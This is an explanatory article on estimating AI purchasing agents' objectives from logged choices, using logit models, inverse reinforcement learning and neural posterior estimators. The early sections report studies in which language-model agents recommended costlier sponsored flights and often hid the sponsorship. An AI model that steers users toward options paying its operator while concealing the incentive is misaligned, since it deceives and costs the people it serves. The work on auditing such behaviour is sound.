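# Inferring AI agents' objectives from logged choices with pretrained neural posterior estimators

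## Recovering what an agent values from the choices it makes

Companies use AI agents to buy goods, book travel and choose suppliers, and these agents can leave a log of their choices. An analyst can use such a log to infer an agent's objective, meaning which features of an option made the agent more likely to choose it, and by how much. Economists have done the same with shoppers, commuters and managers since the 1970s. They use structural models, which derive choices from explicit assumptions about preferences, beliefs and constraints, so that the parameters have an economic meaning. Fitting these models can take a lot of computation. A newer approach is to train a neural network, called a neural posterior estimator, on simulated choices. Given a new dataset, the trained network returns in seconds the preferences that could have produced it, with a probability for each.

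Suppose a manufacturer owns a purchasing agent that a software company operates for it. Every week the agent orders the same part from one of two suppliers. The suppliers match on price, quality and delivery time, but one pays the software company a commission on each order. The manufacturer wants to know how much weight, w, the agent gives to that commission.

In an experiment reported in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models recommended one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost the user nearly twice as much and earned a commission for the company that owned the agent. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) suggested favouring sponsored airlines without requiring it, and 18 of 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, when models brought up a sponsored flight that the user had not asked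 for, they left out the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average, so reading the replies would often not have alerted the user. Commercial placement can also sway newer models. In the simulated shop of *CAVEAT* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, run at its low setting, bought the best product every time until sponsored products took slots near the top of the results, when its success rate fell to 63.3%.

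### Utility and the logit choice rule

An option's utility is its score according to what the agent cares about. In the example, an order's utility is w times the commission it pays, plus terms for price and quality. Those terms cancel when the two suppliers are compared, because the suppliers match on both. If g is the commission gap between the suppliers, in percentage points of the order's value, the commission-paying supplier has a utility advantage of wg.

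If the agent always took the option with the higher utility, every positive w would produce the same log, with all orders going to one supplier. Real logs are mixed. The random utility model accounts for the mixture by adding to each option's utility a random term that the analyst cannot see, and the agent takes whichever option has the higher total. When the random terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is the logit choice rule: an option's choice probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility divided by a noise scale. With a noise scale of 1,

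P(commission-paying supplier) = 1 / (1 + exp(−wg)).

For w = 1, this is 0.73 when g = 1 and 0.88 when g = 2. An agent with w = 0 splits its orders evenly regardless of the gap.

Setting the noise scale to 1 is a convention, also used in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026). Doubling both the weight and the noise scale leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the choices can't be used to estimate the two separately. A fitted w of 2 instead of 1 may therefore mean that an agent gives commissions more weight, or only that it chooses more consistently.

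Real applications have more terms. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying? (2025)* fitted a logit model to the choices of AI agents shopping in a mock store, with weights for price, rating, number of reviews, position on the page and promotional badges. For Claude Sonnet 4, the weight on a "sponsored" tag was −0.135. The tag therefore multiplied a product's odds of selection by exp(−0.135), or about 0.87, which would lower a 10% chance of selection to about 9%.

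Wu and colleagues fitted a model that is even closer to the running example. In their model, the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight depend on a baseline propensity, the extra cost to the user as a share of the user's wealth, and the commission. To estimate the weights, they set the commission at 1%, 10% or 20% of the price and varied the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. With reasoning switched on, the commission weight was 0.35 for GPT-5.1 and 0.01 for Gemini 3 Pro. For Grok-3 without reasoning, it was 229.36. This last estimate is doubtful because Grok-3's baseline propensity was 1.00, and choices that are nearly always the same provide almost no information about how much the commission matters.

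### Choices with later consequences

Many choices change what the agent will face next. The standard example in economics is Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), which models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. In each period, Zurcher could replace a bus's engine at a large immediate cost, or keep it and pay for upkeep as it aged. The unknowns are the replacement cost, how maintenance costs depend on mileage, and how mileage accumulates. Without random terms, the model would imply a fixed mileage at which Zurcher always replaced the engine. Shum points out in *Lecture notes* on the paper that such a model could not explain Zurcher replacing the engine of one bus at 20,000 miles but keeping the engine of another at the same mileage.

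The general form has four ingredients. A state s describes the situation (here the mileage), and an action a is a choice available in it. Transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) give the chance of each next state s′. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one period later. Together with a reward function r(s,a) they make up a Markov decision process. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads:

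Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over next states and V(s′) is the value of being in s′ and choosing by the same rule from then on. The logit choice rule carries over with Q in the place of utility, and at β = 0 it reduces to the one-shot version. V depends in turn on the Q-values of later actions, so the analyst has to solve for all of them together.

Ignoring how choices affect future utility can badly distort an estimate. Suppose the other supplier charges regular customers less, so each order with the commission-paying supplier lowers the agent's discounted future utility by 0.5. At w = 1 and g = 1, the probability of choosing the commission-paying supplier falls from 0.73 to 0.62. An analyst who fitted the one-shot formula to those choices would report w = 0.5, half the true value.

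Econometricians developed this framework, called dynamic discrete choice, mainly to predict how people would respond to new policies. Machine-learning researchers developed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour in a sequential decision problem, mainly to train machines from demonstrations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that both groups arrived at nearly the same mathematics, including the same logit formula.

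Econometrics and IRL still interpret the noise differently. In econometrics, it represents considerations that the agent knows about and the analyst does not, while the most common form of IRL treats it as a preference for varied behaviour. A language model adds another source of noise, because it usually samples its output from a probability distribution. Under any interpretation, the analyst needs some assumption about how rewards turn into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2024)* calls this assumption the behavioural model.

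### From a log to a posterior

Suppose the log holds 100 orders, all with a commission gap of 1, and the agent chose the commission-paying supplier for 73 of them. The likelihood of a value of w is the probability that the model, with that value, would have produced exactly these choices. The likelihood is about 59,000 times as high at w = 1 as at w = 0, and it peaks at w = 0.99.

The prior is a distribution over w that describes which values the analyst thinks plausible before seeing the log. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, which is the distribution over w after seeing the log. With a flat prior, under which all values are equally plausible, 95% of the posterior lies between roughly 0.6 and 1.5. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 moves the peak only slightly, to 0.95. With ten orders instead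 of a hundred, seven of them to the commission-paying supplier, the flat-prior interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.5, and the manufacturer could not rule out that the agent ignores commissions.

A simulator runs the model in the other direction, generating an artificial log from a value of w and a list of commission gaps. An estimator is calibrated if its intervals contain the true value at the stated rate, such as 95% of the time for 95% intervals. Calibration is easy to check on simulated logs, because the analyst chose the true w, but much harder to check on real ones.

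### What the fitted weights describe

The inferred value is an effective reward parameter, meaning a weight in an assumed reward function that best accounts for the agent's choices, whether or not the agent represents it internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes a system's behavioural objective, which perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover, from the objective the system may actually use in its own search for good actions. It notes that arguably even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, namely to behave like a bottle cap. Similarly, in *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) estimate utility parameters and discount factors from language models' choices in economic games, but state that the models "don't actually want anything".

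For many purposes the behavioural description is enough. If w is 1, the manufacturer can predict that doubling the commission gap from 1 to 2 will raise the supplier's share of orders from 73% to 88%, without knowing what goes on inside the agent. But w describes an agent together with its prompt and setting, so the prediction holds only if these stay much the same. Wu and colleagues reworded their system prompt in two ways without changing its meaning and found no significant change in the recommendations. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiment on ten open-weight models and added a thirty-token request from the user for a neutral comparison table first. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on average. For a single agent, a change of that size would lower the log-odds by about 4.5, more than four times the effect of the whole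 commission in the running example.

An inner objective, if the agent has one, matters most when conditions change. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* argues that we should expect a system's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions to follow the objective it uses in its own computation. A weight fitted to past orders is not guaranteed to predict that behaviour, and more than one reward function can fit the same orders.

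### What an agent log contains

A usable log entry records the options the agent had, the information it had about them, and the action it took. For the purchasing agent, that means both suppliers' offers, the commission rates if the agent could see them, its instructions, and the order it placed. The reward is never in the log, so the analyst has to infer it.

Logs that companies keep for billing or debugging may lack much of this. They may record the chosen supplier but not the rejected one, or omit options that a search tool filtered out before the agent saw them. They may not show which version of the model or the system prompt was running. They also don't usually record what the agent expected to happen next. Economists commonly assume that the agent's expectations match the true transition probabilities, but that is a strong assumption for a language model in an unfamiliar market.

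Details missing from the log can reverse the sign of a weight. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* a sponsored tag made all three models tested less likely to choose a product in a given position. In *CAVEAT*, moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 out of 60 to 48 out of 60. The two papers tested different models, but *CAVEAT* also changed the product's position, because its sponsored slots sit near the top of the page. Position has a large effect by itself. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner and about five times as often in parts of the top row. If a log recorded the tag but not the position, an analyst would attribute the slot's effect to the tag. The mock store avoided this problem by assigning badges at random, but in a deployed agent's log the platform has decided what appears where, often for money.

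### Why a reusable estimator

The one-shot supplier example doesn't need a neural network, because ordinary software fits a one-parameter logit almost instantly. Sequential choices take much more computation. Rust's original method, the nested fixed point algorithm, tries parameter values one after another and solves the agent's entire decision problem again for each. Five state variables with ten levels each make 100,000 states, and a single step of the standard solver takes on the order of 10^15 operations (the cube of the number of states), unless the problem has structure to exploit. Bayesian versions of IRL usually sample from the posterior by trying a long series of parameter values, and must start again with every new dataset.

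Since 1993, econometricians have had estimators that avoid solving the agent's decision problem repeatedly when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Rawat and Rust mention a 2026 method with reported speedups of up to a thousandfold. The computing time for a single fit is therefore a weaker argument for a reusable estimator than it used to be.

The number of fits required is a better reason to use an amortised estimator, which takes a lot of computation to train once but almost none to apply to each new dataset. Wu and colleagues needed 41 sets of weights to cover 22 models, most of them both with and without reasoning, for one task and one system prompt. Those weights also go out of date. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that a model update could drastically change the market shares of the products on sale. A firm with fifty purchasing agents, each running on a model that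 its developer updates monthly, would need 600 fits a year. An amortised estimator also needs only a simulator. For an agent that searches, remembers earlier orders and sometimes gives up partway, a program that imitates the process is often far easier to write than a formula for the likelihood.

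## How a network is trained to return a posterior

In neural posterior estimation (NPE), the analyst runs a simulator many times with known parameter values. The analyst then trains a network to estimate, from each simulated log, the values that produced it.

### Building the training set

The analyst starts with a prior on the purchasing agent's commission weight w, here the bell-shaped standard normal distribution used earlier. The analyst draws a value of w from the prior and runs the simulator with it, which produces an artificial log of 100 orders, all with a commission gap of 1. Doing this 10,000 times gives 10,000 pairs, each with a weight and its log.

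Each log then has to become a fixed-length list of numbers, called its summary statistics. When every gap is 1, the only statistic needed is the count of orders that went to the commission-paying supplier. The likelihood depends on the log only through that count, so the count keeps all of the log's information about w.

About 120 of the 10,000 simulated logs (1.2%) will have a count of exactly 73. The weights behind those logs are already draws from the posterior for a count of 73, and they will average about 0.95 with a standard deviation of about 0.22. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a cut through the joint distribution of parameters and data. An older method, approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), makes the cut directly by keeping only the draws whose simulated data are close enough to the observed data. ABC stops working for detailed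 logs, because when gaps, prices and ratings all vary from week to week, practically no simulated log will resemble the real one. A network can instead learn from all the simulated logs how the posterior changes with the data.

The simulator can also account for unknowns that the analyst does not want to estimate. Suppose a supplier's website sometimes fails to load, at an unknown rate. The analyst draws a failure rate for each simulation, uses it to generate the log, and leaves it out of the training pair. The posterior for w then averages over the possible failure rates, as Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026) explain in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*.

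### The loss, and why its minimiser is the posterior

The network's output is a probability density q(w | s) over weights, given the summary s. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

−log q(w | s)

over the simulated pairs, where w is the weight that actually generated the log. This loss is low when the density is high at the true weight.

The right answer gives the lowest average loss, as the logs with a count of 73 illustrate. On these logs, a normal density with mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.22 has an average loss of −0.10. Halving the standard deviation raises the loss to 0.71, because some true weights fall far out in the tails. Doubling the standard deviation raises the loss to 0.22, and returning the prior raises it to 1.39.

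To see why this holds in general, add and subtract the log of the true posterior p(w | s):

E[−log q(w | s)] = E[log p(w | s) − log q(w | s)] + E[−log p(w | s)].

The first term on the right is the expected Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior to the network's output. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The second term is the average entropy (spread) of the posterior, which doesn't depend on the network. The loss is therefore minimised when the network's output is the posterior, provided that the network can represent it.

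The average in this formula runs over simulated logs, though an analyst would rather minimise the error on real ones. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) start from that goal in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*. But there may be too few real logs to average over, and nobody knows the true posterior for any of them. They therefore replace the distribution of real logs with the one implied by the simulator and prior. The loss can then be computed, because every simulated log comes with the weight that produced it.

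The replacement is harmless if the simulator generates logs the way the agent does. If it doesn't (a simulation gap), a low loss is not evidence that the network is accurate on the agent's logs. Two networks could both reach the minimum loss and give completely different posteriors for a log that the simulator never produces.

### The summary network and the inference network

Summaries are hard to design by hand for complicated logs, so most implementations learn them. A summary network reduces the log to a fixed-length list of numbers, and an inference network turns that list into a density. The analyst trains both networks together on the same loss. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source Python library for this kind of estimation, recommends at least two to four times as many learned summaries as parameters.

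The right summary network depends on whether the order of the entries matters. In the one-shot supplier example it doesn't, because shuffling the weeks leaves the likelihood unchanged. A deep set suits this case because it applies the same small network to every entry and averages the results. Its output doesn't depend on the order of the entries and is the same size for logs of any length. However, 73 picks out of 100 and 730 out of 1,000 have the same average, although the longer log supports a much narrower posterior. The analyst can solve this by also giving the inference network the number of entries. A set transformer also compares entries with one another, which takes more computation.

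The order of choices matters when one choice affects the next, as when a supplier gives regular customers lower prices. The summary network then has to process the log as a sequence, and BayesFlow offers recurrent networks and transformers for this.

For the inference network, a common choice is a normalising flow. It starts with a random number z from a standard normal distribution and transforms it into a weight, w = f(z; s). The function f is invertible, and its shape depends on the summary s. The change-of-variables formula gives the resulting density:

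q(w | s) = φ(z) · |dz/dw|,

where z is the value that f maps to w, and φ is the standard normal density. The factor |dz/dw| corrects for stretching: where f spreads the values of z over a wider range of w, the density falls in proportion. The simplest case is w = 0.95 + 0.22z, for which |dz/dw| is 1/0.22 and the result is the normal density from the running example. A curved f can produce a lopsided density or one with several peaks.

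With several parameters, the stretching factor becomes the determinant of a matrix of derivatives. Coupling flows keep this determinant quick to compute by transforming only some of the parameters at a time and using the others to set the transformation. A flow gives the analyst a density to train on, and the analyst can generate as many posterior draws as needed by passing random values of z through f. Flow matching and diffusion models allow more freedom in the network's design, but Kühmichel and colleagues list both as slower because they need many steps to produce each draw.

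### Checking the output

Given a count of 73, the trained network should return a roughly normal density with mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.22, which puts 95% of the probability between about 0.52 and 1.38. For a count of 50, the mean should be 0 and the standard deviation 0.20. For a count of 90, they should be about 2.0 and 0.30. The analyst can check these figures without using the network by multiplying the prior by the likelihood at closely spaced values of w.

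When there is no usable likelihood, the analyst can simulate new logs and compare the network's posteriors with the weights used to generate those logs. One such test checks whether the network is calibrated. It requires hundreds of posteriors, which most methods would be slow to compute but a trained network can produce in almost no time.

A network that returned the prior for every log would also pass that test, because the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 contains 95% of the weights drawn from a standard normal prior. The analyst should also check how much the data narrow the estimate. A common measure is posterior contraction, which is 1 minus the ratio of the posterior variance to the prior variance. For a count of 73, it is 0.95. In their case study, Kühmichel and colleagues estimated the four rates in a model of predator and prey populations. They trained on 10,000 simulations, which takes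 minutes. Contraction was between 0.925 and 0.936, and calibration errors were at most 0.021.

### One log or many

The training set covers the whole prior, including many weights that would almost never produce a count of 73. If the analyst has only one log, most of those simulations are wasted. Sequential NPE avoids this by training in rounds. It trains a first network, applies it to the observed log, and draws the next round's parameters from the resulting posterior. In the running example, the second round would mostly use weights between 0.5 and 1.4. These draws no longer follow the prior, so the method has to correct for the difference to avoid returning the posterior for a different prior.

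The final network is accurate only near the log that guided the simulations. *Two-Phase Rapid Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) describes this as trading amortisation for simulation efficiency. A firm with 600 logs a year would have to simulate and train separately for each one, so it would normally do better with the amortised version.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard method in Bayesian statistics, also starts again with each log. It moves step by step through parameter values, using the prior times the likelihood to decide whether to accept each move, until the values it visits form a sample from the posterior. Unlike NPE, MCMC needs a likelihood, but if the chain converges, it returns the assumed model's posterior for any log, even one that the model would hardly ever generate. An NPE network has no such guarantee outside its training data.

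A trained network can be much faster than MCMC. In *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, Huang, Lee and He (2026) trained a network to combine data from current and past clinical studies. The trained network took about 8 milliseconds per dataset, roughly a thousand times faster than the MCMC-based alternatives. Schmitt and colleagues cite an application to more than a million datasets, which would have taken years with MCMC.

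### Errors that remain when the simulator is right

Even if the simulator describes the agent perfectly, the network only approximates the posterior. One reason is a shortage of simulations. Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, using a model of the particles that weaken steel. When they trained the network on only 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations each, intervals that should have contained the true value 80% of the time contained it 97% of the time, so they were much too wide. Coverage fell to 84% with about 32,000 simulated datasets and to 80% with a million. In the purchasing example, intervals that are too wide could keep the manufacturer from ruling out w = 0 even when the log is informative enough to do so.

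Longer logs need more simulations, because their posteriors are narrower and the network has to locate them more precisely. Frazier and colleagues calculate that a problem with five parameters, ten summaries and 1,000 observations needs at least 178,000 simulated datasets, under an assumption about how smoothly the posterior varies. They note that most applications use a few thousand, whatever the problem. When the summaries are learned too, *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) proves that the number of simulations needs to grow only polynomially with the number of observations. If the network trains many times on the same small set of simulations, it may memorise them and return intervals that are too narrow. Simulating new data for every training step prevents this, but requires a fast simulator.

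The density family can also be too rigid to match the posterior. Deistler and colleagues simulate a ball thrown at an unknown angle and ask which angles could have produced a distance of 13 metres. Low and high angles could, but intermediate ones couldn't, so the posterior has two peaks. The normal density with the lowest loss has the same mean and variance as the posterior, so it would peak between the two, at an angle that couldn't have produced the throw. More simulations wouldn't help, but a flow could represent both peaks. For the commission weight, a normal density is close to correct unless the agent chose the same supplier nearly every time, which makes the posterior lopsided.

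Summaries cause a different problem when they discard information. Suppose both suppliers paid commissions, with supplier A paying one point more in half of the weeks and supplier B in the rest. An agent with w = 1 would give A about 73% of the orders in the weeks when A paid more and 27% in the others, which is 50% overall. An agent with w = 0 would also give A 50%. If the summary were A's total number of orders, the posterior would be about as wide as the prior, however long the log was. It would still be calibrated, so a calibration test wouldn't reveal the problem.

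*Intrinsic Information Rates of Summaries in Simulation-Based Inference* (Bansal, Poudel and Scott, 2026) shows that the network's total error, measured as an expected KL divergence, is exactly the sum of the information about the parameters that the summary discards and the gap between the network's output and the best posterior obtainable from that summary. The paper also proves that the summary has to carry more information as logs get longer. For each parameter, the amount needed grows by about half the logarithm of the number of observations. Going from 100 orders to 10,000 would narrow the posterior for w from 0.22 to about 0.02, and the summary would need to carry about 3.3 more bits. In the paper's experiments, the ranking of summary networks changed with the amount of information they could pass on, so an encoder may win a benchmark simply because it was allowed to pass on more.

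Finally, training may not find the best network available. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* The networks they tested learn from simulated datasets in much the same way, but predict the next outcome instead of the parameters. The networks' predictions came very close to an MCMC reference. The remaining error was concentrated in situations that were rare in training, and parts of it persisted in larger models. Separately trained networks also disagreed with one another, and averaging them consistently improved the predictions. Comparing the answers of several networks is therefore a useful check, though it can't reveal an error they all share.

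### Extending one network to many models

A standard NPE network works for one model and one prior. If the manufacturer added a third supplier or adopted a wider prior, the analyst would normally have to retrain the network. The analyst can avoid this by varying such features during training and giving them to the network as inputs. BayesFlow supports this for the width of the prior, so an analyst can immediately see how much a conclusion depends on that width.

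Other work extends reuse to different data structures. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) concerns a psychological model of how people make quick decisions. It splits any experiment into pairs of conditions, so that one network can handle experiments with different designs. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026) covers models in which parameters vary between groups. A firm could use such a model to estimate the commission weights of fifty purchasing agents together, along with how much the weights vary between agents. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) reuses networks already trained on tables of data instead of building a summary network from scratch.

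*Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) makes the model itself an input to the network. The network receives a list with one entry for the prior and one for each observation. Each entry gives the type of distribution and its known numbers. For the purchasing log, the list would contain a normal prior followed by 100 yes-or-no choices, each with its own commission gap. An analyst could change the gaps, add a weight for delivery time or supply a longer log without retraining.

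To train the network, Ko and Domke drew a new model for each example, then drew parameters from its prior and simulated observations. The models had up to 16 parameters and 256 observations. Training took less than 24 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and the trained network takes about 15 milliseconds per dataset. Adding a type of distribution absent from the original training data took about five more hours of processor time.

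The network's 90% intervals were slightly too narrow on models like those in training, containing 87.5% of the true values. In tests with up to 1,024 observations, four times the training maximum, they contained only 57%. The models in those tests were correctly specified, so the longer datasets alone made the intervals unreliable. Ko and Domke can improve the estimates with importance sampling, which draws parameter values from the network's output and reweights them using the prior and the likelihood. On datasets longer than those in training, this took under half a second and matched or beat the slower methods they tested.

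That correction requires a likelihood, as does the list of distributions the network takes as input. The network also outputs only normal densities and assumes the observations are independent given the parameters. One-shot supplier choices meet these conditions, but the analyst doesn't need a neural network for them. If each order affects the next one's price, the choices aren't independent, and the analyst would still have to write a simulator and train a network for that model.

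## The pretrained estimator built for consumer search models

Wei and Jiang (2025), in *Pre-Training Estimators for Structural Models*, pretrained a network that estimates online shoppers' preferences and search costs from records of the products they clicked on and bought. It is simpler than the networks in the previous section because it returns one estimate of each parameter instead of a posterior.

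### From indirect inference to a trained network

The method descends from indirect inference, which Gourieroux, Monfort and Renault introduced in 1993. The analyst fits a simple auxiliary model, such as an ordinary regression, to the real data, then simulates data from the structural model at different parameter values until the same regression gives the same coefficients on the simulated data. For the purchasing agent that gave 73 of 100 orders to the commission-paying supplier, the auxiliary statistic could be the 73% share, and the search would end near w = 1.

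This search is awkward when the data are choices. If the analyst keeps the random draws fixed, a slight increase in w usually changes none of the simulated choices, until a larger increase flips one. The gap between simulated and real coefficients therefore changes in steps, so an optimiser has no slope to follow.

In *Estimating Parameters of Structural Models Using Neural Networks*, Wei and Jiang (2024) replaced the search with a network trained on simulated datasets, as in NPE. The network takes a list of moments, which are summary statistics such as averages and covariances, and outputs a single estimate of each parameter. It can also learn to output the variance of its estimate. As the number of simulated datasets grows, the two outputs converge to the mean and variance of the limited-information posterior, which is the posterior given only the moments rather than the full data.

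The network can also learn to ignore uninformative moments. Standard moment-matching methods have no mechanism for this, and uninformative moments are known to increase their bias in small samples. In a test on a simple time-series model, adding redundant moments raised the standard method's error substantially and the network's much less.

Wei and Jiang don't expect clear gains for every model. If the likelihood has a formula, ordinary software already works well. If most of the computation goes into solving a dynamic decision problem, as in Rust's model of bus engines, the network doesn't avoid that work, because simulating choices at a new parameter value requires solving the problem again.

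The 2024 network works for only one dataset because its training simulations take prices, ratings and other attributes from that dataset and simulate only the choices. The 2025 network's training simulates the attributes too, so one network can work on datasets it was not trained on. The results below are from the May 2025 version of the 2025 paper. Wei and Jiang revised it in November 2025, and the revision also reports high accuracy on 12 real datasets.

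### The search model

The structural model describes a shopper who sees a list of products and has to click on a product to learn everything about it. Product j gives shopper i the utility

u_ij = β·x_ij + μ_ij + ε_ij,

where x_ij holds the attributes shown in the list, such as price and rating, and β holds their weights. The shopper knows the random term μ_ij before clicking, but learns ε_ij only by clicking. Buying nothing has a utility as well, which can depend on the shopper's own attributes. The first click is free, and each later click has a cost c_ij given by

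log c_ij = α₀ + α·a_ij.

Here a_ij holds advertising attributes, such as a product's rank on the page. The model assumes these affect the cost of searching a product but not its utility.

In 1979, Martin Weitzman derived the optimal way to search. Each product has a reservation utility, which is how much utility the shopper's best option so far would need to have for a click on that product to be just not worth the search cost. The shopper clicks on products in descending order of reservation utility, stops once the best option so far has a higher utility than every remaining reservation utility, and takes that option.

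A program can simulate this shopper easily, but the likelihood is hard to compute. With 15 products there are about 280,000 combinations of products clicked and product bought, and with 35 there are more than 600 billion. An analyst who simulated a shopper many times and counted exact matches with the real record would usually find none.

Simulated maximum likelihood, the usual method for search models, gets around this in one of two ways. The first is to smooth the likelihood so that near misses get some weight, but the estimates then depend on the amount of smoothing. The second is the GHK simulator (after Geweke, Hajivassiliou and Keane), which draws the random terms one at a time from the ranges consistent with the recorded choices. Jiang and three colleagues extended it to search models in 2021. It needs no smoothing but takes much more work to program.

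### A million simulated shops

For the pretrained version, Wei and Jiang simulated about a million datasets and held out 50,000 for validation. Each dataset had between 1,000 and 20,000 shoppers, 15 to 35 products per shopper, two to eight product attributes, up to five shopper attributes and up to two advertising attributes. They discarded datasets in which fewer than 0.5% of shoppers bought anything or fewer than 1% went beyond the free click, because such data contain little information about the parameters. For real datasets with more than 20,000 shoppers, their software splits the data and averages the estimates.

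The simulated attributes have three features common in real shops. Some shoppers see systematically higher prices than others. Many attributes aren't normally distributed, so the simulator turns the initial normal draws into yes-or-no values, ratings from 1 to 5, or skewed continuous values. Attributes are also correlated, and the strength of the correlation varies randomly between datasets.

The prior had to suit datasets with different numbers of attributes, so Wei and Jiang draw the length of the weight vector β from a distribution that doesn't depend on the number of attributes, and then draw its direction at random. If each weight came from its own standard normal distribution, the variance in utility between products would average 2 with two attributes and 8 with eight, assuming the attributes are standardised and uncorrelated. A larger variance makes it more likely that at least one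 product is preferable to buying nothing, so simulated shoppers would buy more often just because the dataset had more attributes.

Because this prior keeps the overall effect size the same, the typical size of each weight shrinks as attributes are added. The standard deviation of a single weight is half as large with eight attributes as with two. An analyst who adds six irrelevant columns to a dataset therefore also shifts the estimator's prior toward price weights closer to zero.

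Software first reduces each dataset to at most 164 numbers, which the paper calls data patterns, for the network to use as input. Most are regression coefficients. One regression predicts which products shoppers click on from the attributes, and another predicts which of the clicked products they buy. Others predict how many products a shopper clicks on and whether the shopper buys anything. The patterns also include the buy rate, the search rate, and the size of the dataset. Each regression slightly penalizes large coefficients. Running every regression at two penalty levels and giving the network both sets of coefficients reduced its validation error.

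The network has three hidden layers, with 512, 256 and 256 units. It has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so zeros fill the inputs for attributes that a dataset lacks. The 17 outputs correspond to 15 possible attributes and two intercepts, and the training loss excludes the outputs for missing attributes.

Wei and Jiang report that the estimates on real data changed little when they varied the network's architecture, the prior or the distribution of simulated attributes. Their software also warns the user when a dataset looks unlike the training simulations.

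### Tests with known parameters

The 12 test datasets came from an anonymous online store, the travel site Expedia, the Chinese retailer JD.com and the hotel comparison site Trivago. In the first set of tests, Wei and Jiang kept the real attributes but replaced the real choices with ones simulated from the search model, so they knew the true parameters and could measure the error. These tests show whether a network trained on simulated attributes also works on real ones, but not whether real shoppers behave like the model.

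The pretrained network had a lower error than simulated maximum likelihood on all 12 datasets, even when the likelihood method used GHK with 1,000 simulations per shopper, 20 times the usual number. The table gives five of the results, averaged over 100 repetitions. The network took about a second each time.

| Dataset | Shoppers | Error, pretrained network | Error, simulated maximum likelihood | Time, simulated maximum likelihood |
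|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops, online store | 10,000 | 0.094 | 0.453 | 10.5 hours |
| JD.com, mobile | 4,069 | 0.234 | 0.273 | 3.6 hours |
| Expedia, Cancun | 2,135 | 0.485 | 1.083 | 2.5 hours |
| Expedia, second-largest destination | 897 | 0.748 | 0.833 | 1.6 hours |
| Trivago, desktop | 2,082 | 0.423 | 1.521 | 3.5 hours |

These errors exaggerate the network's advantage for someone who mainly wants preference weights, because they combine all the parameters and one parameter can dominate. With the more usual 50 simulations, simulated maximum likelihood had an error of 0.795 on the laptop data. Almost all of this came from the search-cost intercept α₀, which it estimated at −5.78 on average against a true value of −5. That would make search costs less than half their true size. Its average estimates of the six preference weights were all within 0.04 of the truth. For those weights alone,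 the published averages and standard errors imply an error of roughly 0.09 for simulated maximum likelihood and 0.07 for the network.

Smoothing distorted the estimated preferences. A compute-intensive grid search found the smoothing factors with the lowest overall error on the laptop data, but even these gave an estimate of −0.63 for the largest weight instead of −1.

The Expedia dataset with 897 sessions falls just below the network's minimum of 1,000. Only 3.8% of its sessions ended in a booking, so only about 34 bookings help to estimate the model's 11 parameters. The network's error was larger on this dataset than on any other, but still about 10% lower than that of simulated maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood has no prior, so in a dataset this small, some of the network's advantage probably comes from its prior, which pulls its estimates towards plausible values.

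### Tests on real choices

In the second set of tests, Wei and Jiang also used the real choices. Nobody knows the true parameters of real shoppers, so they compared the network's estimates with those from simulated maximum likelihood at 1,000 simulations and found a close match.

The match is reassuring about the network, but both methods assume the same search model, so if that model describes the shoppers badly, both can be wrong in the same way. The benchmark is also imprecise. Its error on the Trivago desktop data was 1.521 when the true values were known, so agreement with it on that data is weak evidence of accuracy.

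Trivago is also the dataset that fits the model least well. The site sends users to other sites to book, and the data don't record what happens there. Wei and Jiang counted a click for more information as a search and a click on "View Deal" as a purchase. When a user clicked "View Deal" for several hotels, Wei and Jiang picked one at random as the purchase. The tests behind the low error in the table replaced the real clicks with simulated ones, so they don't show that these assumptions hold. Only the comparison between the two methods used the real clicks, and it can't reveal a problem with the assumptions because both methods relied on them.

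The model also assumes that all shoppers weigh the attributes the same way, apart from the random terms. It can't handle a platform that sets prices in response to demand the analyst can't observe. Wei and Jiang list both limitations as areas for future work, and note that addressing the second would require changing the training data and the network's inputs.

### What the estimate and its standard error mean

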